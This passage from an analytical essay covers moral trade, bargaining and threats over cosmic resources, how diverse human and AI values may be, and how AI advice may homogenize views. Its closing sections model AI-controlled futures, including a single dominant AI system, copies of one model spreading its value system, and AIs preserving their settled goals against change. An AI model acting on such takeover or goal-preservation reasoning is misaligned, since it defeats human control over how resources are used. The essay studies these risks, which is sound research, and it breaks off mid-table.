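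The ecologists care more about the variety of species than about the number of organisms, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as winning. Both camps then get 60 for certain instead of a 50% chance of 100.

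He also draws a curve of possible bargains, on which the ecologists' score is 100 minus the square of the welfarists' score divided by 100. The ecologists lose little from the first concessions: if the welfarists get 20, the ecologists still have 96. Suppose the welfarists have only a 20% chance of winning a fight, so the expected scores from fighting are 20 for them and 80 for the ecologists. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of where negotiators will settle, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Here it gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88, so with a fifth of the power the welfarists get about a third of what they want.

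The gain exists because each camp can satisfy its most important wants first. It disappears if the camps value resources linearly and want mutually exclusive things. In Tomasik's example, one machine wants only paperclips and has two-thirds of the power, and another wants only staples and has one-third. Each values a guaranteed split in those proportions exactly as much as a lottery with those odds, which is the equality described earlier. Camps with linear values can still gain from trade if they need different materials. Paperclips require planets with iron and carbon, while a civilization of simulated happy minds mostly requires stars for energy, so the two could swap planets for stars.

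Some agents would refuse to compromise at all. Suppose someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give her a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all of it has an expected value of half the maximum. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but their views are similar to threshold views, on which dividing the future guarantees failure.

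### The Milky Way and everything else

The difference between value systems that matters most for small groups is which locations they care about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical society in which most people have common-sense values and a few are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians fill all the other reachable galaxies with whatever they think best. Both groups get a future that is nearly as good as possible by their own standards.

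A minority can gain more from trade when the majority cares less about what it gives up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the majority assigns 100 points to the Milky Way and 1 point to all other galaxies together, while the minority values every galaxy equally and owns 0.5% of everything. The minority's 0.5% of the Milky Way is worth half a point to the majority, which would give up as much as half of the other galaxies for it. The trade could therefore raise the minority's share of all galaxies from 0.5% to about 50%. If the majority valued the other galaxies together as highly as the Milky Way, the minority would gain only another 0.5% of them.

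Forethought lists other differences that could still support trade in a technologically mature society. Groups may want different natural resources, such as habitable planets or beautiful regions to preserve. Some will want goods soon, to benefit people now alive, while others can wait. They may also differ in how much risk they accept.

Lack of trust limits moral trade today, and Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that it requires. If Paul agrees to stop eating meat in a trade with Victoria, she needs to know that he has stopped (factual trust) and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway (counterfactual trust). Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make deals easier to find and iron-clad contracts possible, which should solve the problem of factual trust. Counterfactual trust looks harder to establish. Ord thinks contract law can't help with it, because Paul himself may not know what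 he would have done.

### Hybrid goods

Two views are resource-compatible if the same resources can largely satisfy both at once. In Forethought's example, a hedonist who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could pool their resources to build a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Something that scores well on several views, like this society, is called a hybrid good.

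Suppose n groups hold equal shares of resources, value them linearly, and see no value in one another's projects. Working alone, each achieves 1/n of what it could with all the resources. If they all switch to a hybrid good that each considers a fraction h as good as its own favourite, each achieves h, so the switch helps only if h is more than 1/n. With ten equally credible views, a hybrid that is 30% as good according to each would raise the expected value of the future from 10% to 30% of its maximum.

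With two groups, even a perfect hybrid can only double what each achieves. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that multiplying value by 100 would take a hybrid that is nearly optimal for 100 value systems at once, and that in most cases there probably isn't one. If the best use of a galaxy on each view is far better than almost any other use, a hybrid will usually achieve only a tiny fraction of that value for each group, and each would do better to use its galaxies for its own values alone.

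People with similar values can gain less from trading with each other than people with dissimilar values. Suppose Annie and Bob both think that worship is what matters, but they worship different deities, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both deities in one act, so they can't find a hybrid that satisfies them both, though either might find one with Claudia. Forethought calls this a possible "narcissism of small differences". It weakens the hope that a powerholder with almost the correct values would make a good trading partner for someone with exactly the correct ones.

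If the correct view is linear, its followers probably can't gain much by trading with followers of other linear views, so what matters is how much they own compared with those followers. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists' share of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind will be about ten times their share of the population when the bargaining takes place. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, for example, altruists would make up about 1% of the people with linear preferences. The multiple is above one because few people now care about things on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually altruistic. It isn't larger than ten because wealth and reflection could give many other people linear preferences too. Since altruists disagree with one another, followers of the correct view would be only part of that 1%.

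### Moral public goods

People with incompatible projects can still gain from cooperating if they also share a weak preference. In Forethought's example, each of a million people owns a distant galaxy and could fill it with simulations of themselves. Each would also like the universe to contain flourishing civilizations, but values a galaxy of those only a thousandth as much. Acting separately, everyone builds simulations. If they all agreed to build civilizations instead, each would get a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain by their own values. The civilizations are a moral public good, meaning that many people value them a little, but they are worth building only if people do so together.

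The general condition is short. Let x be a person's spending on their own project, y total spending on the shared good, and m the value of a dollar of the shared good compared with a dollar of the project. The person's utility is

x + m·y

If only one person moves a dollar to the shared good, they lose 1 and gain m, which is a net loss if m is less than 1. If N people each move a dollar, each loses 1 and gains m·N, so they will contribute only if N is at least 1/m.

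Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* guesses that m lies between 1 and one in a million, with each order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, ten powerholders are enough to fund the good in a sixth of cases, 1,000 in half, and a million in nearly all. This is a reason to spread power widely even if most people are rivals, when the auction does little.

A second calculation in *Moral public goods are a big deal* adds ordinary comforts, which have diminishing returns. It assumes that ten billion people share $100 trillion and that each values self-simulations five billion times as much as the shared good.

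| Who decides | Comforts | Self-simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination matters as much as the number of people here. The second and third rows have the same number of people, but those in the second fund none of the shared good.

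The problem in the second row is free-riding. Each person would like to keep building simulations while the others pay. Forethought first hoped that voluntary contracts could solve this, then became skeptical. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs is in each person's interest, but one person can block it by refusing. If 90% is enough, each person has a reason to sign only if their signature is likely to be decisive, which is rare in a large population. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Forethought concludes that the best available method is a government that can tax people for goods they vote for.

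Paul Christiano reached a similar view about ordinary redistribution. In his post *Moral public goods*, a kingdom has a million peasants and a thousand nobles, and each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Welfare is logarithmic in income, and each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant, so by his own values giving a coin away does a hundredth as much good as keeping it. If all the nobles give, the peasants receive a thousand coins for each coin a noble gives up, and each noble finds this ten times better than keeping his coin. On these assumptions each noble's favourite tax rate is about 45%, though none would donate alone. Christiano thinks the argument supports rates of roughly 30% to 70%, and he extends it to animal welfare, the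 arts and the prevention of human extinction.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more confident about present institutions. It argues that democratic governments can keep supplying public goods and accommodating reasonable pluralism in the far future, and that adapting these institutions is better than inventing radical new ones. This agrees with Forethought's conclusion, at least on taxation.

Large groups can also split into smaller ones. A nationalist who values her nation's good 100 times as much as the universal good would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people. Forethought's other example has twenty people, two from each of ten nations. Each values a dollar spent on their nation's glory at 80% of a dollar spent on copies of themselves, and a dollar spent on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, at 11%. Forethought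 says that each pair would rather fund its own nation's glory, but this is true only if the pair expects the others to keep funding hedonium. If all twenty fund hedonium, each person gets the value of $2.20 spent on copies of themselves for every dollar they contribute. If one pair switches to national glory while the others continue, each member of that pair gets about $3.60. If every pair switches, everyone gets $1.60.

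Coordination doesn't help everyone, either. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes regardless of what it achieves, so making those causes cheaper wouldn't change what they spend. Spreading power can even reduce funding for a shared good. Suppose each person wants only one unit of private goods and cares faintly about the shared good. A dictator with 1,000 units takes one and spends 999 on the shared good. If a hundred people split the same 1,000 units, they might take one each and spend the other 900 on it.

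People with different values might also pool resources for something bad. Forethought worries that they might punish wrongdoers excessively or leave vast regions of space empty, though it doesn't expect this to be the main effect, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. If moral realism is true, many people may place some weight on the best use of resources, so they would naturally pool resources for it. But a coalition of humans might create happy human-like minds when other kinds of mind could flourish far more on the same resources.

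### Threats

Ord notes that moral trade could reward bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat so that vegetarians would pay him to stop. Ord isn't very worried, because if offers to pay made things worse, people would stop making them. The same trick is more dangerous at the scale of galaxies. A galaxy's owner who says he was going to build something terrible may have planned to do so anyway, or he may have made the plan so that others would pay him to drop it.

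In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob cares a great deal. Alice threatens to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he complies or refuses, he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, Bob can always decline and be no worse off.

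A threat can cost its target everything even if it is never carried out. Suppose that Alice and Bob own 50 galaxies each and neither values what the other does with theirs, so they have nothing to trade. Now suppose that Alice can use one of her galaxies to do harm that Bob counts as a loss of 100 galaxies. Ignoring the galaxy she uses, she has 50 and he has −50 if talks fail. Because galaxies can be transferred one for one, the Nash bargaining solution gives each side an equal gain over that outcome. Alice ends up with all 100 galaxies and Bob with none, a gain of 50 each.

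If Bob is known never to give in, Alice gains nothing by threatening him, but she may not believe it or may want to make an example of him. If she carries out the harm because he refused, she has executed the threat. Forethought also expects that people with the correct values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody executes a threat. That would undo the advantage that trade gives a small share.

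### Which moral views gain from trade

*Convergence and Compromise* considers the main kinds of moral view, assuming that a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes to carrying out threats. The table shows how likely trade is to produce a mostly great future, one that achieves most of the possible value.

| The correct view | With some executed threats | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded; bads subtracted from goods before the bound applies; bads not much heavier than goods | Likely | Likely |
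| The same, but bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded above and below; goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely: net zero at best | Likely |
| Bounded above, with no lower bound or a much deeper one; counted separately | Unlikely: probably worse than nothing | Likely |
| Unbounded; bads not much heavier than goods | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| Unbounded; bads much heavier | Unlikely | Doubtful |

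In the first row, goods are so plentiful that a small amount of harm makes no difference when the two are added together. The third row is the earlier case in which goods and bads both reach their bounds and cancel, except that the bads now come from executed threats. In the fourth row, additional harm still counts after additional good has stopped counting.

The last two rows are the linear views. Preventing threats isn't enough for them to do well, because trade between linear views gains little unless the correct one happens to be resource-compatible with its competitors. Trade therefore does most for views that modest resources can satisfy, and Forethought recommends giving such views the small fraction they need, since the others would lose almost nothing. However, the earlier comparison of moral theories suggests that the linear views may have the most at stake.

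### When one moderate ruler would do better

In a future with many value systems, people can threaten one another, while a lone ruler has no one to threaten or fear. A ruler with moderate, common-sense values might want comfortable lives for people in the Milky Way and no cruelty anywhere.

If the correct view is bounded, and a flourishing Milky Way is enough to reach the bound, this ruler achieves nearly all possible value. A pluralistic future does no better even if it avoids threats. If goods and bads count separately, the pluralistic future does far worse once anyone carries out threats on a large scale, because its value is then zero at best. The ruler's advantage depends on avoiding large-scale harm himself, and common-sense values don't guarantee that, since people who hold them now run factory farms.

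On a linear view the ruler achieves almost nothing, because he leaves the other galaxies empty, and a pluralistic future is better unless threats push it below zero. Let b be the share that the correct view holds after trade, t the fraction of all resources that goes to executed threats, and w how bad a unit spent on threats is compared with how good a unit spent well is. The future is then worth about

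b(1 − t) − w·t

If b is 10% and harm and good have equal weight (w = 1), the future falls below zero only when threats take up more than about 9% of all resources. The threshold drops to about 1% if harm has ten times the weight of good, and to about 0.1% if it has 100 times the weight. Harm could weigh this much because the correct moral view says so, or because suffering takes fewer resources to produce than happiness. Forethought warns that threats could make such a future worse than extinction. It would then also be worse than a future in which a single-goal AI filled space with harmless junk.

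Coordination on moral public goods may add to the danger from threats, because a group that pools its resources behind one shared value gives an extortionist a single target. Forethought doesn't think this would leave the group worse off overall by the group's own standards, but people who care mainly about preventing suffering would bear the risk without much of the benefit.

### Remedies

There are few proposals for preventing threats. Forethought says that public writing on threats is very limited, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them, and that it hasn't studied them closely. Its main recommendation is to try hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up a great deal. When b is 10%, w is 10 and threats take up 1%, the future has slightly negative value. A safeguard that stopped all threats but consumed half of everyone's resources would raise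 that value to 5%.

A legal system that forbids threats could help, but Forethought isn't sure that all parties would accept one or that it would last. Parties who profit from threats have a reason to refuse. Powerholders could also demand verifiable commitments from anyone who leaves the solar system, as they might with destroyers. The essay's bibliography lists a third idea, Tobias Baumann's 2018 proposal of surrogate goals. Roughly, Bob would adopt a trivial concern, such as whether anyone builds a certain useless object, and respond to threats against it as he would to threats against animals. If Alice then threatened to build the object and Bob refused her demand, she would do only trivial harm by carrying out the threat. The method works only if Alice finds the new target at least as tempting as the old one, and it wouldn't stop her from extorting him.

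Some of Tomasik's suggestions for compromise in general also apply to threats. Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate by default and withdraw cooperation from anyone who cheats. This becomes difficult across great distances. A congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, our region of galaxies, would need about 110 million years for each round of messages, and a distant galaxy could destroy any inspectors sent to check on it. Tomasik suggests putting a balanced mix of factions in every galaxy so that they can restrain one another locally, though this would also put every faction within reach of its enemies.

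Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave, when everyone is still close enough to bargain and to check what the others are sending. But the settlement would have to bind minds that keep learning and changing for billions of years, and he doubts their goals would stay the same that long.

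## How diverse a human-directed future would be

A settlement made before the first probes leave could protect many value systems only if people who held them were parties to it. According to Premise 2, they would be. Human opinions vary, but they will affect distant galaxies only if the people who hold them control resources when lasting decisions are made. For example, an emperor whose subjects follow fifty religions may still spend his whole treasury on temples to his own god.

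Power is unevenly distributed today, but no one is close to a monopoly on it. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the three richest men are together worth about $1 trillion, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

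### What surveys of values show

Much of the evidence on how human values differ comes from the World Values Survey, which has surveyed about 450,000 people in 105 countries since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) studied the 76 countries that had taken part more than once, using 406,185 respondents' answers to 40 questions that appeared in every wave. They scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how far apart the country averages were in each of the seven waves.

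Countries' average answers moved apart on 27 of the 40 survey questions. Their spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. In the survey's first data from Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest data, the share has fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

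Forethought cites the same survey as evidence that countries generally shift toward secular values and self-expression as they industrialize. The two findings are compatible because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half even as both became more tolerant. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a 2025 survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, reports a similar combination of shared change and cultural difference for 150 rules of daily behaviour.

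The divergence may not continue. Jackson and Medvedev found the clearest increases in the first five waves and little change after that. In the 33 countries with data from each of three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s. They warn that the pattern may be specific to the decades after decolonization and the Cold War. The survey does show that value differences between countries persisted through forty years of globalization.

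The 76 countries studied appear to hold far fewer than 76 independent value systems. Two underlying dimensions account for about 81% of the variation between countries. Neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values, and countries with similar religions tend to have similar values. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend.

A more basic problem is that the questions are about life on Earth. A Swede and a Pakistani who disagree about divorce might both be content with a Milky Way full of comfortable families, making both easygoers in the auction model. Two neighbours who give identical answers to all 40 questions might want to fill galaxies with incompatible things, such as untouched nature and blissful minds. People's stated values also differ from the values that guide their spending. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires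 own $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. It estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, equal to about 6% of that income, so differences in their opinions about good causes affect only that amount.

### Why present agreement may not last

Much of what people with different outlooks agree on, such as the value of health, is useful for almost any purpose. Forethought compares someone who thinks only pleasure matters with someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter. Both can support better health, but a life engineered for maximum pleasure might be a uniform state of bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second person would consider almost worthless.

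Some agreement also comes from pressure. Many countries abolished the slave trade because Britain pushed them to, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. People who own galaxies and don't need trading partners would have less reason to conform. They could also change themselves far more than people can now, by enhancing their bodies, uploading their minds, or relying on AI advisers with different training. People who start out alike could therefore end up with little in common.

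In a 2024 essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that losing a single ingredient of human value could make the future worthless. Without boredom, for example, a civilization might replay one perfect experience forever.

A slightly wrong standard can agree with the right one about every familiar option, so someone with limited power who follows it will still choose well. A superintelligent optimizer searches a vastly larger set of options. If the two standards disagree about the unfamiliar ones, the option that scores highest on the wrong standard may be no better than a random one by the right standard. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.

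Carlsmith asks why Yudkowsky's worry about AIs wouldn't apply to humans too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering, often have the same education and habits of thought. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians could disagree about which pleasure is best.

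Imperfect agreement isn't enough to produce this result. Suppose two people rate a million possible futures, and their ratings follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9 throughout. The future one of them rates highest will, on average, be 90% as far above the mean in the other's ratings. The argument therefore works only if the correlation collapses among extreme options, or if a few futures are so much better than the rest that a small gap in ratings is a huge gap in value. Carlsmith acknowledges that a defender would need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. He doesn't endorse the bleakest conclusion, and he thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer.

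In a LessWrong thread about the essay, *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, readers disagreed about why people cooperate. One argued that most people care about one another's preferences for their own sake. If so, a powerful person might leave room for other people's projects even if he saw no value in them, which would support premise 2. Another thought that people are mostly selfish, and that they obey laws and trade because doing so benefits them. A ruler who no longer needed anyone's cooperation would lose that motive.

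If human values diverge under reflection, premise 2 becomes easier to defend and premise 3 harder, because "something near" the correct value system would then be worth little.

### A mistake that a billion people share

Even great variety is no protection against a mistake that everyone makes for the same reason. Pollsters have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, n people are worth only

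n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people when we average their opinions. With a correlation of 0.1, a billion people are worth about ten. With a correlation of 0.01, they are worth about 100.

The formula concerns averages, but a hedge only needs some people to avoid the mistake and to control resources. The treatment of farmed animals shows how much the second condition matters. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and Forethought estimates that humans now kill about 200 million chickens a day. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, this looks like a moral catastrophe. Countries' growing differences over divorce and euthanasia did not prevent it.

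If the objectors are right, the correct view is already present here. Many people think factory farming is wrong, and some have stopped eating meat, so premise 3 holds. But the objectors control little of what happens to chickens. Suppose they own 3% of a future civilization's resources and use all of it well, while everyone else spends 4% of their own resources on something as bad, per unit of resources, as the objectors' projects are good. If nothing else matters, the harm slightly outweighs the good, and the future is worse than an empty one even though the hedge included the right view.

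The objectors could perhaps pay the others to stop. That would be cheap if the others hardly cared about the practice, but people who eat meat today generally like it, and nobody has paid them to stop on a large scale. It may also matter why the error is so common. If people overlook the suffering of chickens mainly because meat is tasty and cheap, good substitutes could end factory farming without changing anyone's moral view. The same people might then be just as careless about the next group whose labour or bodies were convenient to use, and that group might be no more able than chickens to campaign for itself.

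Which shared practices count as errors depends on the moral view we use to judge them. A total utilitarian, for example, might regard the small modern family as another moral catastrophe. Forethought estimates that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Many societies moved to smaller families for similar reasons, so their agreement gives us little extra evidence about whether the change was a mistake.

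### How control could narrow

Humans could also keep their varied opinions while power became concentrated among fewer of them. Forethought notes that capital is much more unequally distributed than labour, so if AI did most of the work, wealth would shift toward a smaller group of owners. If one country came to dominate the world, political power might belong only to its citizens or its rulers. A coup could leave even fewer people in charge. Stefan Torges warns in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Forethought, 2026) that unconstrained control of powerful enough AI could give one person or a small group a decisive advantage.

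A small group could control a country that still holds elections. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a scenario in which the candidate who offers people the nicest material benefits wins. Voters are getting richer and don't object, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what everyone else believes. Early in this process, people might hold as many different values as ever, but hardly any of those values would affect how the country used its resources.

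The survey data give some idea of what the world would lose if a single country took control. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer countries tend to have values further from the global middle, and so do countries whose citizens agree more with one another. Sweden and Norway, for example, have a strong consensus on accepting divorce and abortion, whereas people in India and South Africa disagree more. A rich, cohesive country would therefore be an especially narrow sample of human values. Both associations are weak, though, and the link with income was not significant in separate tests of Asia and Africa.

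Whoever has power could lock in their arrangements so that later generations cannot undo them. Lock-in isn't always bad for diversity. A permanent division of the galaxies among thousands of groups would protect pluralism from later conquerors, while a permanent constitution based on one ideology would end it. In either case, diversity would depend on the values powerholders hold at the time of the decision, which may be far less varied than those that would have developed given time.

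It is not obvious when people should bargain over the future's resources. Forethought suggests that if everyone bargained today, many people would get most of what they want from modest goods, leaving plenty for those with larger ambitions. Once people are very rich, more of them may compete for galaxies. But people today have done little moral reflection, and they might permanently give away things they would later have valued.

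Delay is also dangerous because some values gain influence faster than others. People who care about the distant future save more, and they may choose to have more children. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one group's wealth grows 1% a year faster. After a thousand years, that group owns about 21,000 times as much as the other, whose share of the economy is close to zero even without any coup or persuasion. Forethought sees some hope in this process because altruists may be unusually patient, but adds that a patient group can also be completely misguided.

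Majority rule can make a future uniform even if power stays widely spread. Suppose ten equal groups each want to use their own territory for one unusual activity that the other nine mildly dislike. If the civilization votes on each activity separately, each loses by nine votes to one. If every group would accept the other nine activities in exchange for its own, a single vote on the whole package would pass unanimously. Forethought warns that people may also vote to show loyalty to their social group rather than for good reasons.

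### Advice from the same few AIs

People could also come to want the same things because they take advice from the same machines. Most research on this so far has looked at people's writing. In an experiment summarized in *Technohybridism* (2026), people wrote with the help of a language model set up to favour one side of a debate. The model changed both the arguments they made and the attitudes they reported afterwards. In a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles.

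Other experiments measure whether using AI makes a group of people more alike, and several find that it does, even as each person's work improves. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes one in which writers who used a language model produced less varied argumentative essays as a group, and another in which writers who received AI ideas produced better stories that were more similar to one another. It also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, which found that AI made the writing simpler and more uniform but left the core content the same. This last finding is mildly reassuring for value diversity as a hedge, because a shared style doesn't imply shared goals.

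The effects also depend on what we measure. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to three ways of writing stories with AI. When the AI did the most creative work, each story combined an average of 4.07 genres, compared with 3.45 in stories written without AI. This count shows more variety within each story, but it doesn't directly measure how similar different writers' stories were. As the AI's role grew, writers relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, mystery and science fiction, probably because these are common in the AI's training data.

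Science is a closer parallel to a human-directed future, because scientists decide what to work on. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues in which AI raised individual scientists' output and citations three to five times but narrowed the range of topics studied across science. Each scientist therefore has a strong reason to keep using AI, even if the field narrows. The paper also argues that AI can change the conclusions scientists draw, and that AI-written peer reviews are already changing the criteria applied to all papers. If so, AI can influence people who never use it, through institutions that do.

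None of this shows that AI advice makes people's deepest values converge. Most of the experiments that *Technohybridism* describes involved single sessions or limited samples, and *The convergence paradox* points out that a set of texts can become less varied even if the writers' thinking does not. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) expresses more concern, because millions of people now use a few dominant AI systems, but it also says that researchers still have much to learn. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites work suggesting that language models could instead widen the range of ideas, depending on how people use them.

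Even so, powerful people relying on one AI adviser for moral reflection would be much more serious than writers borrowing a plot. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 powerholders adopt whatever moral view the same AI recommends. The 1,000 would then hold at most 101 independent value systems. In the auction model, if bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one in 10,000 people, the expected value of the future would fall from about 9% to about 1%, assuming the adviser was no more likely to be right than a person chosen at random. A more accurate adviser could make the future better despite the loss of diversity, but the 900 would then be relying on that AI's moral judgement almost as much as if it had taken control.

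Flattering AI advisers would create the opposite problem. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and can help them act on it, and Forethought expects many people to use AI the same way. People's values would stay varied because no adviser challenged them, but their mistakes would persist for the same reason.

Consulting several different AIs might reduce excessive agreement. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares people who write without AI, with one general assistant, and with two assistants that have different roles, and measures how much ideas vary across writers. The reasoning is that one assistant may pull many people toward similar ideas, while two could expose them to a wider range but might also distract them. Assistants giving moral advice would need to differ in more than their roles, because two copies of the same model with different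 instructions could still make the same moral mistake.

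## What would make an AI population diverse in its values

A thousand people who take moral advice from one AI may hold far fewer than a thousand independent value systems. The same could be true of a population of AIs that controlled resources directly. According to premise 5, if an AI directs the future, one value system will control nearly all resources. Sharing power among many AIs would avoid that only if the AIs valued different things.

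### Copies and value systems

Suppose five companies each develop an AI model and run 200,000 copies of it with identical values. The million AIs hold only five value systems. In the powerholder model, if one in 10,000 powerholders is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a million independent powerholders achieve about 50% of the possible value and five achieve about 0.05%. The other 999,995 AIs don't increase the value achieved, because a copy has the right values only if the original does.

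Copies of an AI can do different work, such as drafting contracts or designing bridges, without differing in values. They count as having different values only if they would use a galaxy's resources differently.

The effect of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, is harder to estimate. If customers fine-tune each of the five models in 100 ways, there are 500 variants. These would achieve about 5% of the possible value if their values were fully independent, but 0.05%, as before, if fine-tuning changed only skills and manners. The true figure is presumably in between.

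Copies of one AI help to fund moral public goods because they all agree on which good to pay for. But they also share one set of values, so if those values are wrong, the good they fund may be worth nothing on the correct view.

### When a few AIs would do better than many people

These figures assume that bodhisattvas are as rare among AIs as among humans, and there is little reason to expect that. The table shows what percentage of AIs would have to be bodhisattvas for five independent AI value systems to match various human-directed futures. It assumes that one human in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and, except in the last row, that one in 10,000 is a rival.

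| Human-directed future | Expected value | AIs needed, if the rest are easygoers | AIs needed, if the rest are rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler chosen at random | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.01% |
| Ten powerholders | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 powerholders | 9% | 2% | 9% |
| A million powerholders | 50% | 13% | 50% |
| A million, with one in 100 a rival | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Five AI value systems would match ten human powerholders if bodhisattvas were twice as common among AIs as among humans and the other AIs had modest wants. To match a million powerholders, bodhisattvas would have to be about 1,300 times as common, unless many of the humans were rivals.

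If every AI is either a bodhisattva or a rival, the last column would be the same for one AI or a million, because none of them would give up distant galaxies for little in return. On a linear view, diversity among AIs is therefore worth having only if some of them are easy to satisfy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a version of the last column in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if we knew how to make one AI in ten good, we could perhaps get a tenth of the universe by making many AIs and hoping that the good ones would strike a deal for us. If the other AIs were easygoers instead of rivals, five AIs would achieve 41%. But Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are nowhere near a 10% success rate, because developers grow AIs through training and can't aim precisely at a complicated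 target. A thousand AIs would then want a thousand slightly different strange things, none of which included flourishing people.

The 41% also assumes that each company succeeds or fails independently. If all five use the same method, and it has a 10% chance of working for everyone and otherwise fails for everyone, they have made only one independent attempt, and the expected value is 10%, the same as for one AI. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* makes the related point that if advanced AIs are much alike, whether the first one is aligned will largely determine whether the later ones are.

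### What makes AIs alike and what makes them differ

Developers train their models on much the same human writing. Barnett relies on this when he expects unaligned AIs to share human moral concepts, but it is also a reason to expect the AIs to resemble one another. Training methods also spread between companies, which hire one another's staff and imitate whatever works. If a method systematically distorts values, every company that uses it gets the same distortion.

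Copying is a third pressure toward uniformity, because running another copy of a model is far cheaper than training a different one. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026) compares AIs with empires, which must delegate to grow. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer a province risks that the general will want the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself instead, so a single value system might spread much further than any ruler's did.

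The most obvious source of variety is that several companies, in several countries, train AIs for different customers. Until someone learns how to align very capable AIs, developers may also try many approaches, then copy the first that seems to work. AIs' values would then vary most during the period when each system was least likely to have good ones.

Developers could also create variety deliberately by training models with different learning rules, data and environments, then seeing what moral views emerged. In principle this could produce as many value systems as anyone had the money to train. But each one adds to the risk of creating a destroyer, and the variety works as a hedge only if the resulting AIs get some resources.

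Long separation also creates variety, since a probe in a distant galaxy would mostly have to make its own decisions. Beren suggests that a maker who expected the probe's values to drift might decide not to send it, because it would then be no better than somebody else's probe. Fear of divergence could therefore limit how far one value system spreads and leave the remaining galaxies to others.

Self-modification has a less predictable effect. AIs that could rewrite their own values might explore views no human has considered. But an AI with a settled goal has a reason to preserve it, because a future self with a different goal would neglect it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* discusses the possibility of extremely stable institutions that could pursue any of a wide variety of values. Such stability would preserve existing differences between AIs but prevent new ones.

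### Four kinds of AI control

How these forces combine depends on how AIs come to share control. The last column below assumes that AIs become bodhisattvas and rivals at the same rates as humans, one in 10,000 for each.

| Who controls resources | Independent value systems | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant system | 1 | 0.01% |
| A million copies of one model | 1 | 0.01% |
| Models from five developers | At most 5 | At most 0.05% |
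| 10,000 separate lines of competing AIs | At most 10,000 | At most 43% |

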